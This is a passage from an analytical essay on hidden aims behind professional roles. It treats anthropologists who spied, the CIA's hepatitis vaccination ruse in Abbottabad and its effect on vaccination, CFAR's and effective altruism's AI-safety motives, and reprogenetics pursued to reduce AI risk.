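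The council was right that the publicity could hurt innocent anthropologists. But Boas's letter could hurt them only because the spying had happened, and if he had stayed silent, they would have remained at risk without knowing it. Price reports that colleagues raised the same objection to his own research eighty years later, telling him it could endanger fieldworkers' lives. He took this seriously, since a false suspicion of spying can get someone killed in a region controlled by a hostile army, and concluded that the field needed clear rules against covert work.

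Price (2001), in *The Shameful Business*, published a letter about the censure by the anthropologist Leslie Spier, who had witnessed it thirty-two years earlier. Spier doubted the common claim that the council had formally expelled Boas. He thought that Boas's term had ended and nobody had re-elected him. Spier also remembered that Boas was Mason's great friend and had introduced him to Central America. So Mason had used Boas's good name as part of his cover, and Boas had unknowingly helped him. Spier called the affair shameful but, unlike Price, thought that the association should not involve itself in what its members did outside its own business.

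Lothrop spied again during the Second World War, when the cause was much easier to defend. The FBI sent him to Peru in 1940, and he pretended to be doing archaeology while he watched trade and politics. By August 1941 he worried that somebody would ask "why an archaeologist spends most of his time in towns asking questions." He expected a Rockefeller Foundation grant to protect him for a while, because it made him the link between the government and the archaeologists in the field. Those archaeologists were really digging, and they would have come under suspicion too if Peru had exposed him.

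The FBI valued Lothrop's reports and passed some of them to the president. It later tested his main informant by asking for reports on made-up events, and the informant sent back full accounts of an anti-Jewish rally that never took place and of a German spy who didn't exist. Lothrop refused to believe that the man was lying, and resigned. Some of his work may still have been useful, but the case shows how easily spies can overestimate what they have learned, which matters when weighing the benefits of a cover against its harms.

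Members of the American Anthropological Association voted in June 2005 to rescind the censure. Their resolution, *Uncensoring Franz Boas* (2005), "entirely repudiates the 1919 motion." Price had complained in 2000 that the association's ethics code did not specifically ban spying or secret research. The *AAA Code of Ethics* (2012) tells members to be open about the purpose and sponsors of their work, which a spy could not do while spying. They must also disclose any interests that affect the work or that people might reasonably think affect it, which goes further than the rule in Moore's case.

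### The vaccination campaign in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations without telling them why. They started in a poor part of the city in March 2011 and moved a few weeks later to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they got any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian exposed the ruse on 11 July.

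The vaccine was apparently genuine, but the secret aim still changed the work. Hepatitis B vaccination usually takes three doses, the second a month after the first, so a doctor who wanted to protect the children in the poor neighbourhood would have stayed to continue the course. The Guardian reported that the team left without giving the second dose.

The Pakistani Taliban had long told parents that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a real plot, and did so in religious edicts and sermons. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) estimated the effect on vaccination, using government survey data on 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on the child's vaccination card.

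They couldn't simply compare children born before and after the news, because something else might have changed in Pakistan at the same time. So they also compared districts. Where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, they expected parents to hear more Taliban propaganda and to believe more of it. If $H$ is the share of children vaccinated in districts with high Islamist support and $L$ is the share in districts with low support, the basic idea is

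$$\text{effect} = (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}}) - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}}).$$

Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage, cancels out. The full analysis measured Islamist support by degree and left out children whose parents were probably still deciding when the news broke. The table shows the fall associated with one standard deviation more support for Islamist parties, a typical difference between districts.

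| First dose of vaccine against | Average share vaccinated | Fall in percentage points | Fall relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | 5.8 | 14% |
| Diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | 45.3% | 5.4 | 12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | 5.4 | almost 20% |
| All of these | 24.9% | 5.7 | 23% |

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022), the published version of the study, compares districts that are further apart in Islamist support. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile relative to those at the 10th. The vaccine that Afridi's team had used was not one of those studied.

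Before the news, vaccination rates had followed similar trends in the more and less Islamist districts, which supports the comparison. The number of vaccination drives didn't fall more in the more Islamist districts, so the most likely explanation is that parents there refused. They also became less likely to take sick children to a doctor. For the polio and diphtheria vaccines, the fall was about three percentage points larger for girls, who were the main subject of the sterilisation rumours. An increase of one standard deviation in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, compared with an average of 0.9.

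The method can't detect a loss of trust that was equal everywhere, so the total harm may have been greater than estimated. It also can't fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the Taliban propaganda that followed. The fall was larger in districts where people distrusted mainstream media, which suggests that the propaganda did much of the damage. But the CIA had given the Taliban their best evidence, and a planner could have foreseen that they would use it.

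The damage also eased with time. Children born after mid-2012 were less affected, perhaps because vaccinators had begun working with local religious leaders and carried videos explaining that vaccines were compatible with Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann contrast this with other medical scandals, after which researchers have found that distrust lasted for generations.

Something similar had already happened in Nigeria. In 2000 The Washington Post reported on a drug trial that Pfizer had run on Muslim children there. *We are not guinea pigs* (2021) compares children born to Muslim and non-Muslim mothers before and after the report, and finds that Muslim mothers afterwards had fewer of their children vaccinated against tuberculosis, polio, measles and other diseases, even though the trial had tested a drug and not a routine vaccine.

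### Why colleagues and the public bear the cost

A mother in Abbottabad can't tell a spy from an honest vaccinator, since a good spy does everything an honest vaccinator does. She can only decide whether to trust vaccinators in general. Say that a vaccination is worth $b$ to her, that letting in a spy would cost her $c$, and that she thinks the chance of a spy is $p$. She should open the door only if

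$$(1-p)\,b > p\,c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

If she thought a spy would be 199 times as bad as a vaccination is good, she would refuse once she believed that more than one vaccinator in 200 was a spy. Pakistan had about 110,000 female community health workers in 2014, and the true share of spies was surely far below one in 200. But she had just learned that there was at least one spy, and she had no way to know how many there were.

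Honest vaccinators then lose her trust through no fault of their own. The child loses the vaccine's protection, and so do the neighbours whom the child may infect. Starting in July 2012, attackers killed seventy health workers in Pakistan. The Taliban accused health workers of being CIA spies, but they also had other reasons for violence, so it is hard to say how many would have died without the ruse. None of these people had agreed to the risk, and most could not have known about it.

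The people who planned the ruse gained any information it produced and suffered few of these harms, except for Afridi, whom a Pakistani court sentenced to 33 years in prison. A planner who thinks the cause is important enough will be tempted to assume that nobody will find out. An honest calculation would include the chance of exposure, the number of children whose parents would then refuse, and the effect on other people's future operations, because covers that may each look worthwhile together use up the trust they all depend on.

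Not every hidden motive carries this risk. If parents learned that a vaccinator worked only for the wages, they would have no reason to refuse, because their child would get the same vaccine and the vaccinator would want nothing else from the visit. The same is largely true of a vaccinator who works for prestige. Afridi's campaign was different because it used the access that parents give to vaccinators for something they would have refused if he had asked.

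A participant doesn't have to disclose every aim that would make people refuse her. A racist patient might refuse a surgeon who gives money to a civil rights group, but she doesn't have to tell him about her donations, because they don't affect the operation. Afridi's aim, by contrast, determined which streets his team visited and what they hoped to take from the children. A participant with an outside aim can therefore ask whether it changes what she does to the people who let her in, and whether they would object to that change. If the answer to both is yes, she is using the field as cover, however good her cause.

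In January 2013 the deans of twelve leading American schools of public health wrote to President Obama protesting the use of vaccination programmes for espionage. The White House later announced that the CIA had promised to stop. The deans had no part in the ruse, but they train people whose work depends on strangers being willing to let them in.

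## Rationality training and effective altruism as routes to work on AI risk

People who attend a workshop run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) share a house with their instructors for four and a half days, try out new mental habits, and talk to near-strangers about their careers and private troubles. CFAR recorded about 1,900 attendances at such events from 2012 to 2020, which it describes as its first active period (CFAR, 2025). Anna Salamon, who was often in charge, wanted to teach people to think well and also wanted some of them to help prevent an AI catastrophe. CFAR was more open about the second aim in some years than in others.

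### An aim that outlasted its classes

CFAR began as part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and its first workshops in 2012 included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped these classes from the official programme. Salamon has since said that AI safety remained a motive for her, though she thinks Julia Galef and some other colleagues didn't share it. She says it led her to try to keep control of the organisation and influenced which applicants she admitted. It also made her want to teach Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change a person's confidence, because she thought students would need it to follow the argument that AI is dangerous.

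The curriculum is the easiest of these to defend. Bayes' theorem belongs in a course on reasoning whatever anyone thinks about AI, so students still got what they paid for. Teaching it may not have helped Salamon's cause much. One reader replied that a short story about postage stamps had convinced them that AI would soon kill everyone, when they knew nothing about Bayes.

Admissions are harder to defend, because an applicant who wanted to reason better about running a school couldn't know that the process might favour people who were useful to AI safety. Salamon's colleagues also had grounds for complaint. Galef and Michael "Valentine" Smith joined in 2012 to build a *cause-neutral* organisation, which would teach reasoning without favouring any particular use for it. Salamon admitted in 2016 that she had "goofed this up" with both of them, and blamed poor planning rather than deviousness.

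CFAR later said that a large majority of its donations in these years came from donors worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. A good part of the workshop fees came from effective altruists, who were more willing to pay $3,900 because they expected to become better at doing good. Someone who came only to learn to reason was therefore attending a workshop that donors supported for another reason, and got good value only if the teaching was the same as it would otherwise have been.

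### The new mission of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety. It would try to improve how people in the fairly small groups working on existential risk think, both individually and together. It hoped to reach AI researchers, effective altruists who were choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" willing to work seriously on how thinking works. CFAR believed AI safety needed better thinking more than additional supporters, especially supporters who had picked up the conclusion without the reasoning behind it. The general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent community of people interested in rationality and partly because it needed the fees.

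Nine days later CFAR explained what it would keep of its old neutrality. Staff would give students all the information the students would want, including information they thought might lead students to the wrong conclusion. They would try to introduce students to skilled thinkers regardless of what those thinkers believed. They would also avoid anything that "would work less well if the algorithm behind it were known".

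This last promise is stricter than a duty to disclose. An instructor might tell her class that she hopes some of them will work on AI, and then seat the best mathematicians beside MIRI's researchers at every dinner. She has disclosed her aim, but the seating plan would probably work less well if she explained it to the students at the time.

### What "for its own sake" could mean

In a comment on Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016), Salamon said the organisation's proper subject was "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk." She called this totally different from the mission the post described, but said she hadn't worked out how to explain it clearly and asked for help.

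The phrase can be read without contradiction, because people often value something both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon lists sight, health and knowledge among the goods that we welcome for themselves as well as for what they bring. On this reading, CFAR had two aims. That leaves open what the staff should do when the aims compete, and it is the kind of double aim that Du Bois warned researchers against.

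On a more interesting reading, existential risk is the *reason* for valuing rationality for its own sake. Suppose a lonely widower joins a choir because he has heard that people with close friends live longer. He is unlikely to make close friends if he sees the other singers only as a way to live longer. He has to come to care about them, so that when one of them falls ill he worries about his friend, even though he joined for his own health. Reasoning could work the same way. People who study an argument only to confirm that AI is dangerous will tend to miss its flaws, and they will probably be bad at working out how to make AI safer. So someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe has good reason to want more people who care about finding the truth, whatever it turns out to be.

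The widower can't decide to care about the singers. He can only put himself in a situation where he might start to care, as MacIntyre's child might come to love chess after first playing for sweets. An organisation has an easier option, which is to hire people who already love the subject. Leah taught at CFAR for a year and described the job as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". She wasn't there because of existential risk, although some of her colleagues clearly were.

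The phrase can therefore describe a coherent arrangement in which the organisation exists because of worry about AI but chooses what to teach out of a love of good reasoning. This arrangement is close to Benson-Tilsen's motivational firewall. The phrase has since reappeared in arguments for reprogenetics.

We can test whether an organisation really works this way by asking what it would do if the two concerns diverged. Suppose a new exercise makes students better at judging arguments, and many of them then conclude that people exaggerate the danger from AI. Staff who valued reasoning for its own sake would keep the exercise and ask what the students had noticed. If they dropped it, their claim to value reasoning for its own sake would mean very little. They could still honestly close the whole organisation if they learned that better reasoning did nothing to reduce existential risk. By Salamon's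 own account, her worry about AI had already influenced the curriculum and admissions, so CFAR's early years don't fully fit this reading.

### Whether openness was enough

Some readers of the 2016 announcements were relieved that CFAR had declared its aim. One argued that this would help people work together. If staff, supporters and students all know that the others are committed to AI safety, and know that the others know it, they can make plans that depend on one another's. They can't rely on each other as much while the organisation presents itself as roughly neutral.

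The most detailed objection came from a donor, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the earliest workshops. The donor expected that if CFAR's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people worried about AI, they would discover and teach methods of reasoning that supported the worry. Students would then get the best of the tools that encourage people to reduce AI risk, which might not be the best tools overall. This could happen even if everyone were honest, because people who give priority to AI may think in similar ways and would mostly be learning from each other.

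The donor also doubted that anyone would notice if CFAR failed. A layperson can look up the average global temperature or count the nuclear warheads a campaign has secured, but only a technical expert can judge progress on AI risk. CFAR proposed to train those experts, who might then see it as a source of wisdom and hesitate to accuse it of failing.

The donor appreciated CFAR's transparency but didn't think it could solve this problem. That seems right, and it fits the experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest still gave biased advice. A student who knows that her teacher worries about AI can discount what the teacher says about AI, but she can't tell which exercises the teacher never thought of. The donor was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers, even if they took up half its effort. But the donor argued that spending all its effort this way would add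 a few more seminars and lose so many ideas from people with other interests that it might increase AI risk.

A defender of the change answered that the number of seminars doesn't measure the benefits of coordination, and that some problems are important enough to work on even without clear feedback. These are good reasons for people to work on AI safety, but weaker reasons for the same people to run what was then the main school of applied rationality.

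Another reader suggested having two organisations, as when Open Philanthropy split off from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Salamon guessed that there wasn't enough money or staff for both, though Galef was about to launch a small project under CFAR that would take no position on AI. A second donor had held back from CFAR because it already seemed to favour some causes, and promised to give more to a cause-neutral institute than to CFAR. So CFAR may have lost money as well as trust because of an aim it played down.

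A recent participant who was sceptical of MIRI's work had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least "pretends to be separate". Such sceptics were probably the most useful critics CFAR could have had. Openness about the AI focus would put some of them off, but they couldn't make an informed choice without it. Timothy Chu, commenting on Zolayvar, suggested that if the AI focus badly damaged CFAR's reputation, the same group could start a programme under another name, and people might not remember or care who was behind it. That would protect the brand, but it would mean giving up the openness CFAR had just promised.

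One reader proposed a thought experiment that would test the first donor's prediction. Two copies of CFAR start with the same staff, and one works on rationality in general while the other works on AI safety. After two years apart, each writes a curriculum on the other's subject. If the AI group's general curriculum were as good as the general group's own, the narrower focus would have done little harm. Nobody could run this experiment properly, but CFAR could have asked outside teachers to look for gaps in its curriculum.

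### The relaunch and the charge about participants' interests

After about five quiet years, CFAR announced two pilot workshops in September 2025, each for about 25 people. Most would pay between $2,000 and $5,000, depending on their income. Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR until 2019 and had been its curriculum director, replied that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from going.

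Sabien wrote that he had seen certain staff put participants' interests behind various agendas, which were often unstated and not only about AI. He thought at least 95% of participants had no problem, but that staff who saw an interesting use for one of the others might try to manoeuvre that person into serving the staff's own values. He gave no examples and said he was being as specific as he could. Another commenter objected that a charge this general would hang over CFAR for years because nobody could answer it.

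Sabien pointed out that satisfied participants can't refute his charge. If one participant in twenty had a bad experience, someone who asked ten of them at random would have about a 60% chance of hearing no complaints ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). But this doesn't show that the charge is true, since one would also hear no complaints if nothing had gone wrong.

Salamon denied it. She said she had always felt a duty of care, and that when she had an agenda relevant to a particular participant, such as recruiting for AI safety, she "generally" told them. In her view, the staff had met basic standards of honesty, kindness and confidentiality throughout. But she accepted that she had harmed people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't ready for outside pressure. Most of them were not participants in the main workshops, and many were desperate to be useful against AI risk. Some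 felt their lives wouldn't matter if they stopped working at a place like CFAR or MIRI. Salamon also suspected that a number of participants had suffered subtle damage to their skills and outlook that was hard to track.

Benson-Tilsen often found CFAR's events very helpful, but thought they had also damaged people's thinking fairly often, because CFAR, and perhaps Salamon in particular, did far too little to treat newcomers as people who could help write the group's shared story. Salamon accepted much of this criticism. Such harm can occur even if nobody has a hidden agenda. If everyone a newcomer admires at a workshop already agrees about what matters most, she may adopt their view without anybody trying to persuade her.

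Neither of the main witnesses was neutral. Salamon was about to run new workshops, and another commenter said that Sabien had been very unhappy with how CFAR treated him as an employee. Their accounts are partly compatible, since Salamon could have told participants about her own agendas while a colleague kept quiet about other agendas.

One of Salamon's colleagues described AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists), a series of workshops that recruited for MIRI and said so on its website. The colleague believed that most or all participants had a technical interview before they came. Yet about a quarter of the programme was *circling*, a practice in which people talk intimately about what they feel towards one another in the moment. The staff were trying to help participants with their inner conflicts while judging whether they would fit in at MIRI. The colleague recalled that it could feel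 callous to spend days in deep conversation with someone and then fairly quickly decide against them in a staff meeting. The colleague knew of no one the staff had exploited or treated badly, and invited anyone who knew otherwise to say so.

These participants knew why MIRI wanted to meet them, so the workshops weren't using rationality training to hide recruitment. They resembled therapy with someone who is also deciding whether to hire you. A candidate who mentions her depression while circling can't take it back before the staff meet to discuss her. Declaring the aim let people decide whether to come, but the organisers could also have kept anyone who heard such confidences out of the hiring decision.

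In a CFAR fundraising appeal in late December 2025, Salamon wrote that she had been scared about AI all the time, and that the participants she thought most deserved attention and most wanted to invite back were mostly those who might do good AI safety work, give money or spread the culture. She said that she and some colleagues had too often tried to do something "to" their guests. She had also sometimes withheld information about how CFAR worked so that outsiders couldn't criticise its plans, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the 2016 promises. These admissions support part of Sabien's charge, because they show that an outside aim affected how staff treated participants. They don't show that anyone knowingly acted against a participant's interests.

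CFAR said it no longer decided what to do by working backwards from AI safety, although Salamon's own motives "do and don't relate" to AI safety. CFAR now asks participants to judge the workshops by benefits they can see in the near and medium term. Salamon worried that people who practise deferring to teachers about strange mental exercises, because they believe this will somehow help with AI risk, might later defer to someone running a cult. Instructors now work very part-time, so that fewer depend on CFAR for their income or sense of purpose.

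The new approach gives up the main reason earlier donors supported CFAR. CFAR had enough money left for about four months, had lost roughly $28,400 on its November workshop, and expected to lose about $130,600 on four more in 2026. Salamon wrote that if CFAR couldn't survive this way, the plan was to close it rather than return to the old approach. Such a promise is easy to make while CFAR still has money, but outsiders can at least check whether CFAR keeps it.

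### The charge against effective altruism

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student in development policy at the University of Antwerp, lists CFAR among the key organisations of effective altruism and makes a similar charge against the whole movement. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'*, Gleiberman (2023) argues that the movement has had two versions from the start. The *public-facing* version encourages people to give to proven charities for the global poor. The *core* version, which leaders and committed members discuss among themselves, is mainly about AI and other existential risks. She argues that because phrases such as "doing good" fit both, the first version could win the movement credibility and recruits, some of whom then moved on to the second.

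Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists published online. She collected more than 12,000 documents and based the paper on 4,836 of them. She chose not to interview members, because leading organisations coach them on how to talk to outsiders and she expected franker statements on their forums. The documents are good evidence of what people wrote and when, but weaker evidence of why they presented the movement as they did.

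Her best evidence concerns the founders.

| Founder | Public work on poverty | Interest in existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Had the idea for Giving What We Can, whose members pledged at least 10% of their income to fight poverty | Was working with Bostrom by 2004, and at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when the idea came |
| Nick Beckstead | Helped launch its first US chapter in 2010 and spoke to the media about poverty | Was writing about existential risk by 2010, and finished a thesis on the far future in 2013 |
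| William MacAskill | Became the movement's public face through talks and articles about effective giving | Included existential risk among the movement's causes in forum posts from 2010 |

In 2012 MacAskill also wrote approvingly that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that the arguments about existential risk often convinced them later.

This evidence refutes the common story that effective altruists discovered existential risk only after years of funding malaria nets. It doesn't show that their work on poverty was a pretext. Ord could have cared about both poverty and existential risk, and he could have listed a cause without thinking it the most important one. MacAskill has said that he took a long time to come round to *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The 2012 remark comes closest to revealing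 a strategy, but someone can notice and welcome a pattern without having planned it. Gleiberman herself has no doubt that everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good, and she says its core agenda was "hidden in plain sight".

Some effective altruists reply that the ambiguity comes from the idea itself. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell, 2023), which isn't a response to Gleiberman, defends a definition of effective altruism as the project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. Under this definition, someone who thinks we can't influence the distant future may decide to buy malaria nets, while someone who thinks we can may end up working on AI. One movement can therefore include both people without either hiding anything. That is a fair reply about the idea, but people who had only heard about the nets would still have a false picture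 of the movement.

Another reply is that misleading newcomers would be pointless. One member who helped write an introductory speech said that a brilliant pitch about poverty would be useless, or worse, if the next person a newcomer met talked only about AI, so the speech stressed the variety of causes. This reasoning is sensible, but it concerns one speech and doesn't show how people introduced the movement in 2012. By 2019 and 2020, MacAskill and Benjamin Todd, another early leader, were saying publicly that outsiders wrongly thought the movement was just about poverty. Gleiberman quotes them as evidence that the confusion was real. Their statements are also evidence against a continuing attempt to hide the core agenda, though they came several years after the confusion began.

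How much people lost by the confusion depends on what they gave. Donors who paid for malaria nets got what they paid for, and the nets protect families equally well whatever the person who recommended them thinks about AI. A student who spent evenings building a local group because she thought it fought poverty has a stronger complaint, since part of her work may have recruited people for a cause she hadn't chosen. Some students in her position were later persuaded to support that cause and were glad of it, but she was entitled to know about it before she volunteered her time.

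In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), Gleiberman goes further and calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". *Transhumanists* want people to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. In 2002 one of them, James Hughes, advised the others to win support by stressing safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists later turned their optimism into warnings about AI and biotechnology while continuing to promote the same technologies.

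This history doesn't show that the warnings were insincere, because transhumanists have a strong reason of their own to want safety. Gleiberman discusses Bostrom's argument that delaying the settlement of space by even a second would cost an enormous number of possible lives, but that preventing existential catastrophe matters far more than speed. A simple calculation shows why. If a good future would last a billion years, reducing the chance of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as starting it

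$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

years sooner. A transhumanist who accepts this should be willing to wait a very long time for safer technology.

Gleiberman is more convincing about what the public understands by "existential risk". Since Bostrom counts never reaching technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI might be one. Most people who hear that a charity works to reduce existential risk probably think of extinction, and some of them would welcome such a ban. If the charity's staff would oppose it, they should tell these people before accepting their money.

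## Reprogenetics pursued to reduce the risk from AI

In its fundraising appeal, the Berkeley Genomics Project, a small organisation that promotes reprogenetics, says that the technology would spare many people disease and is one of the top few priorities for reducing existential risk from AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen founded the project in late 2024. According to Mother Jones (2026), he had spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that nobody alive was clever enough to make advanced AI safe. He therefore hopes reprogenetics will produce cleverer people, but he doesn't ask society to accept it for that reason. Borrowing an old formula from CFAR, he described his position as reprogenetics for its own sake, for the sake of reducing existential risk.

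### What parents can choose now

In about 44% of IVF cycles, patients have their embryos screened for extra chromosomes and single-gene disorders. Companies such as Nucleus Genomics also sell *polygenic* scores, which add up the small effects of many genes to estimate an embryo's risk of a common disease or its likely IQ. The gains in IQ are small, partly because parents can choose only among their own few embryos. A 2019 calculation cited by Mother Jones put the average gain from screening five embryos at 2.5 IQ points. Nucleus says the science has advanced significantly since then.

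Editing an embryo's genes is at a much earlier stage. In 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited, and went to prison for it. In 2026 a Columbia University team changed two sites in the DNA of single-cell human embryos, as Tangermann (2026) reported in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*. Nobody carried these embryos to term. The team used base editing, which avoids the chromosome damage that older methods cause by cutting both strands of DNA, according to Moran's *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all prohibit using edited embryos to make babies.

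Benson-Tilsen wants much stronger methods that don't exist yet. Scientists would grow eggs or sperm from other cells and then apply repeated rounds of selection or editing, or choose whole chromosomes. He has in mind increases of 30 or 50 IQ points, which is 12 to 20 times the estimated gain from screening five embryos.

### Why smarter people might make AI safer

Benson-Tilsen explained his motive in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, where HIA stands for "human intelligence amplification". The main argument has four steps:

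1. Strong reprogenetics would let many parents have children who are far more intelligent than they would otherwise have been.
2. Some of these children would grow up to have ideas that nobody has now, such as how to align a powerful AI or how to keep everyone from building one for a century.
3. Such ideas help people prevent a disaster more than they help people cause one. Someone trying to build a dangerous AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, but the first failure to make such an AI safe might kill everyone.
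4. So more intelligence would make a disaster less likely.

He adds that if millions of brilliant people were already curing cancer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it. Cleverer AI researchers might also recognise the danger sooner.

The third step is the weakest, because designing a more powerful AI takes new ideas too. Benson-Tilsen also appeals to a *reversal test*. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one. This is a fair challenge to someone who merely prefers things as they are. It is a weaker argument for a large, sudden increase in intelligence among some children, since laws and customs have had time to adapt to people as they are now.

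He invited counterarguments and wrote that he could possibly talk himself out of the work.

### Whether there is time

Even if scientists perfected the technology tomorrow, the first children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up. Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics is almost useless if an AI able to take over the world arrives within 15 years. In an *FAQ* on this objection, he replies that nobody should be confident it will, because AI systems have mostly copied skills from human data and remain well behind people at forming good new concepts. That argument has been harder to sustain since OpenAI's model solved long-standing mathematical problems in autumn 2026.

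His other reply is a calculation. Let $h$ be the chance each year that a fatal AI arrives, and suppose that smarter people would make the world safe in year 50. Bringing that date forward to year 40 raises humanity's chance of survival by

$$(1-h)^{40} - (1-h)^{50}.$$

If the yearly risk $h$ is 5%, the chance of survival rises from 7.7% to 12.9%, a gain of about five percentage points. If $h$ is 10%, the gain is about one point. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the chance of an AI turning on humanity by 2050 at around 20%. If the yearly risk is constant and matches that estimate, the gain is about six points.

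The calculation assumes that advocates can speed up the technology by ten years and that smarter people are certain to succeed. If advocates gain only one year, and smarter people have a one-in-five chance of succeeding, the gain at $h = 5\%$ falls below a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figures for the value of the future would still consider that gain enormous. Short timelines therefore weaken Benson-Tilsen's motive but don't remove it, though they give him good reason to compare reprogenetics with work that could help sooner. He makes that comparison and ranks a global ban on AI research as a top priority.

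### A purpose that does not depend on AI

Benson-Tilsen proposes that the field's purpose should be to empower parents to make genetic choices for their own children. *The principle of genomic liberty* turns this into a political right, which he compares to freedom of speech. The right would protect parents from the state even when their choices are unwise, but states could still ban some choices, such as those that are clearly very unsafe or that would leave a child permanently unable to communicate. He makes the exception for communication because he expects children to grow up and say whether their parents chose well, so that later parents can learn from them.

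He arrived at this purpose by asking what went wrong with eugenics. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he notes that eugenicists included conservatives, socialists and aristocrats, and that they disagreed about how heredity worked. He suggests they shared the belief that some traits are Good and others Bad, that this matters enormously to everyone, and that "we" should therefore make sure children are born with the Good ones. He doesn't think coercion was what they had in common. A government that paid only light-skinned people to have children would force nobody to do anything, but its policy would still be eugenic and wrong.

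This belief easily leads to coercion, because a benefit to the whole of society can seem to outweigh one person's freedom. Governments forced or pressured hundreds of thousands of people into sterilisation. Some eugenicists first defended sterilisation as a way to protect the gene pool. When geneticists showed that it would barely affect the gene pool, because healthy people carry so many hidden genes, these eugenicists still supported the policy and said it would save society the cost of caring for children they considered undesirable.

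Preventing human extinction would be a larger benefit than any the eugenicists promised, so an advocate who used it to justify reprogenetics would have a stronger argument for pressuring parents than those eugenicists had. One precedent is C. P. Blacker, a physician mentioned in *Existential Health Care Ethics* (Kellis, 2025), who called for eugenics during the Cold War to produce more intelligent managers of nuclear competition.

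This is the main reason Benson-Tilsen wants a motivational firewall. He thinks high intelligence is a good trait, but denies that this entitles anyone to impose it. He compares eugenics to a ministry that makes everyone say true and useful things. A person can believe that some statements are better than others and still oppose the ministry.

A critic can reply that parents impose their choices on a child too. Benson-Tilsen grants that some people call even this eugenics. He answers that a child who doesn't exist yet can't choose, and that parents are the next best people to choose for her. This is a better argument against letting the state decide than against leaving some traits to chance.

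### What the public purpose rules out

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes general access to the technology. Someone who cared only about AI might offer it first to families likely to raise cautious, public-spirited children, but he rejects this because he thinks selecting who benefits would be largely infeasible and morally fraught. He also thinks society has a strong interest in equal access once the expensive early stages are over, since companies already help parents reduce their children's risk of disease.

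This is a smaller concession than it seems, because he has another reason to favour general access. He argues elsewhere that if only a few people had the technology, a reckless minority might capture it, whereas wide access would help the majority restrain them. We can't learn much about a firewall from this case, because his motive and the public purpose both support general access.

Other parts of his proposal conflict more with his aim of reducing the risk from AI. Parents would have a very strong right not to use the technology at all, so he couldn't support a law requiring everyone to raise their children's intelligence, even if he thought it would prevent a catastrophe. A blind couple could choose to have a blind child. Parents who wanted a gifted artist could accept a somewhat less conscientious child, who might be of no use in AI research.

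His proposed right of "altruistic liberty" makes the boundary less clear, because it would let parents choose traits that would help their child contribute to other people's wellbeing. A couple could therefore decide to have a child who might make AI safer, which is consistent with the firewall because the choice remains theirs. It would be harder to defend an advertising campaign that told couples they had a duty to have such a child.

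### Which traits to study first

For now, the motive of reducing AI risk rarely conflicts with the field's public purpose. Benson-Tilsen says the technology for reducing disease would be almost identical to the technology for raising intelligence, apart from the genes involved. In *Projects that might help accelerate strong reprogenetics*, he lists areas such as reproductive epigenetics and chromosome engineering, which could help a family with a history of heart disease as much as one that wants a child with high mathematical ability.

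The field's purpose and a participant's private aim could favor different choices when researchers decide how large an increase in intelligence to aim for. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum said that a charity working to eliminate lead exposure can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. Benson-Tilsen, writing there as TsviBT, called this fantastic if true. But his most important reason for wanting advanced biotechnology was that humanity would benefit from having more "very very smart people", and removing lead doesn't produce them. He added that this was his background motive and not one of his concrete aims.

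Suppose the genes for exceptional intelligence slightly increased the risk of autism. Benson-Tilsen knows of a weak correlation between autism and IQ, though he says most mental illnesses are less common among people with high IQs. A researcher worried about AI might decide the extra risk was worth taking. Under the public purpose, she would have to publish the trade-off and leave the decision to parents. She could also breach the firewall without misleading any parent if she spent most of her budget on extreme intelligence when most parents wanted healthy children.

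### Speed against safety

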